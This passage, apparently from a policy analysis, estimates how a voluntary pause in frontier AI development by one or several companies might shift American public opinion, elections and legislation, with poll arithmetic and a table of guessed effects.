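A much larger survey could detect the 1.6-point rise. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 and plans to repeat the survey regularly. If weighting widens its margins of error as much as it widens The Economist/YouGov's, the margin on a change between two such surveys would be about 0.9 points. But many other events between the surveys could also change opinion. If a company announced a pause halfway through a survey, the effect would be easier to measure, because researchers could compare answers from just before and just after the announcement.

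A change of this size would have little effect on elections if the newly concerned people behaved like other concerned voters. In The Argument's poll, about 7% of voters who thought extinction likely put AI among their top two issues. Even if none of the newly concerned had done so before, the share of all voters who did would rise by only about 0.2 points (7% of 3.2 points), or one voter in 450. A pause could make AI more important to voters in other ways, for example by keeping it in the news for months, but there is no measurement of that effect from any earlier warning.

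### A short halt after an incident and a long voluntary one

If a company halts work briefly after an incident, the halt is easy to explain as a pause to fix a fault, as when an airline grounds an aircraft, without assuming that the company fears for humanity. Outsiders learn that something went wrong, and some will conclude that the company is careless. The company can later make up much of what it loses during the halt. But the incident gives officials something specific to investigate, and the hearings and letters that followed the attack on Hugging Face suggest that this can matter more to them than the halt.

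A long voluntary pause costs the company more each month, so publicity becomes a less plausible motive. It also gives journalists new reasons to cover the pause, such as a rival's next model or the paused company's falling revenue, so the effect on opinion might fade more slowly. But people may suspect that the company has run short of money or that its training has failed, especially if it says only that its safety methods are inadequate. OpenAI faced that suspicion after a two-week halt.

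The company could publish the evidence that frightened its researchers, in enough detail for outsiders to test. Some of that evidence might help others build the dangerous system, so the company would probably have to share that part privately with evaluators or governments. Critics may not trust the evaluators either. Olson reports that Anthropic has suggested METR, which tests AI models, as an outside evaluator, and that sceptics object to financial and personal ties between the two. A government institute such as Britain's AI Security Institute might convince more officials, because it has no shares in the company and no interest in protecting a competitor.

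A long pause has another drawback. Amodei has written that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, or those projects will pull ahead. A similar limit applies between companies, since one that is three months ahead and pauses for a year will spend most of that year behind its competitors. Its researchers could then no longer warn from experience with the most capable models, and rivals would have less reason to bargain with it. So although the most expensive pause might be the most credible at the start, it might also leave the company with the least influence by the end.

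### A lone pause and one that rivals join

Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too, a commitment that Gizmodo called halfhearted. Futurism reported that Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would need several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI innovation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If every company waits for the others to stop, none will, and supporters of a lone pause hope that one company could break this deadlock by going first.

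*Coordinated Pausing* describes a less risky way to start. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too. The companies then study the danger, take precautions and resume only when they meet safety thresholds. In the voluntary version, the only penalty for refusing is public pressure. That pressure is weak if opinion moves by only a few points, though investors, staff and large customers could also apply pressure.

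The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that studies internet policy, doubts that governments could make a wider pause work. It argues that the United States, China, Russia and others would not trust one another enough to stop, that each would have a strong incentive to defect, and that nobody could enforce the agreement against a powerful state. This is a serious objection to a permanent global ban, but a three-month pause by a few American companies would need much less trust. On 12 September, the heads of four rival labs took only nine hours to endorse a slower pace. They did not settle what "slow" meant, and an agreement would be most likely to fail over that definition.

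A joint pause would probably get more people's attention than a pause by one company, partly because it could affect their savings. Olson reports that the mere suggestion of a pause caused global markets to dip, and according to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. That attention could turn some people against a pause. In August, 26% of Americans told Just Capital that a broader economic downturn would be a major problem if AI development paused. Among daily users of AI, the group most supportive of a pause, 40% said so.

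The next table applies the same arithmetic to three kinds of pause. Its inputs are guesses based on the differences described above, and all the shifts fall within the range used earlier.

| Kind of pause | Share who hear | Shift among them | Change at first | Part that lasts | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short halt after an incident | 25% | 4 points | 1.0 point | 50% | 0.5 points |
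| Long voluntary pause, alone | 50% | 8 points | 4.0 points | 75% | 3.0 points |
| Long voluntary pause that rivals join | 70% | 8 points | 5.6 points | 75% | 4.2 points |

A joint pause would slow AI more than a pause by one company, but it would be weaker evidence of any one company's sincerity, because each participant would lose fewer customers to the others and the leader might keep its lead. A company that pauses alone gives up its lead to competitors, so Sacks and Gurley's objection hardly applies to it. A company that starts alone and invites others to join could get some of the credibility of a solo pause and some of the larger slowdown of a joint one, if the others accept before it has fallen far behind.

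### Effects on governments

Officials can respond to a pause even if no poll changes. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research which found that political elites and institutions mainly determine policy when the public pays little attention to an issue. Most bills need 60 of the US Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so if 57 senators already support a bill, a pause that persuades three more could decide whether it passes. The estimated effect on opinion therefore can't be converted into a probability of legislation, and the few past cases differ too much from one another to provide a basis for estimating one.

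These cases suggest that a specific request helps if whoever receives it can grant it. OpenAI dropped its exit terms within a week because critics had objected to particular clauses that the company could delete. The pause letter also made a specific request, but it needed every leading lab to agree or a government to force them. The extinction statement requested no particular measure, so politicians could quote it in support of plans they already had. If a company paused without naming a rule it wanted, officials would be just as free to praise its caution and do nothing.

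The effect of a pause on policy would also depend on its timing. The pause letter probably had its clearest influence in Brussels, where members of the European Parliament were already negotiating the AI Act and could add rules to it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic when the FRONTIER Act was before Congress and dozens of House Democrats had asked for hearings. But pending bills can stall. The whistleblower bill that followed the 2024 resignations was still in committee a year after its introduction.

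Governments also differ in how receptive they are to warnings. Rishi Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI and hosted a summit within six months of the extinction statement. Donald Trump heard warnings from four company heads and still refused to slow down. These cases are few, and a drafted bill and a willing government make a new law more likely even without a warning. The cases can therefore suggest when a pause would be most likely to influence policy, but not how much the pause itself would contribute.

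By these standards, early 2027 would be a mixed time for an American company to pause. Congress has the FRONTIER Act and a draft Senate bill to work from, and Democrats will control both chambers. But Trump could veto a limit on training, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. A request for independent audits would have a better chance, because most Americans support independent standards and the White House has already accepted voluntary outside audits. Britain, which wants an international agreement during its G20 presidency, might also welcome a paused company's evidence.

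The company could increase the pressure by promising not to resume until Congress passed a particular provision. That would make its request clear, but it would also make delaying the bill an easy strategy for opponents, since each month would add to the paused company's losses while its competitors gained customers.
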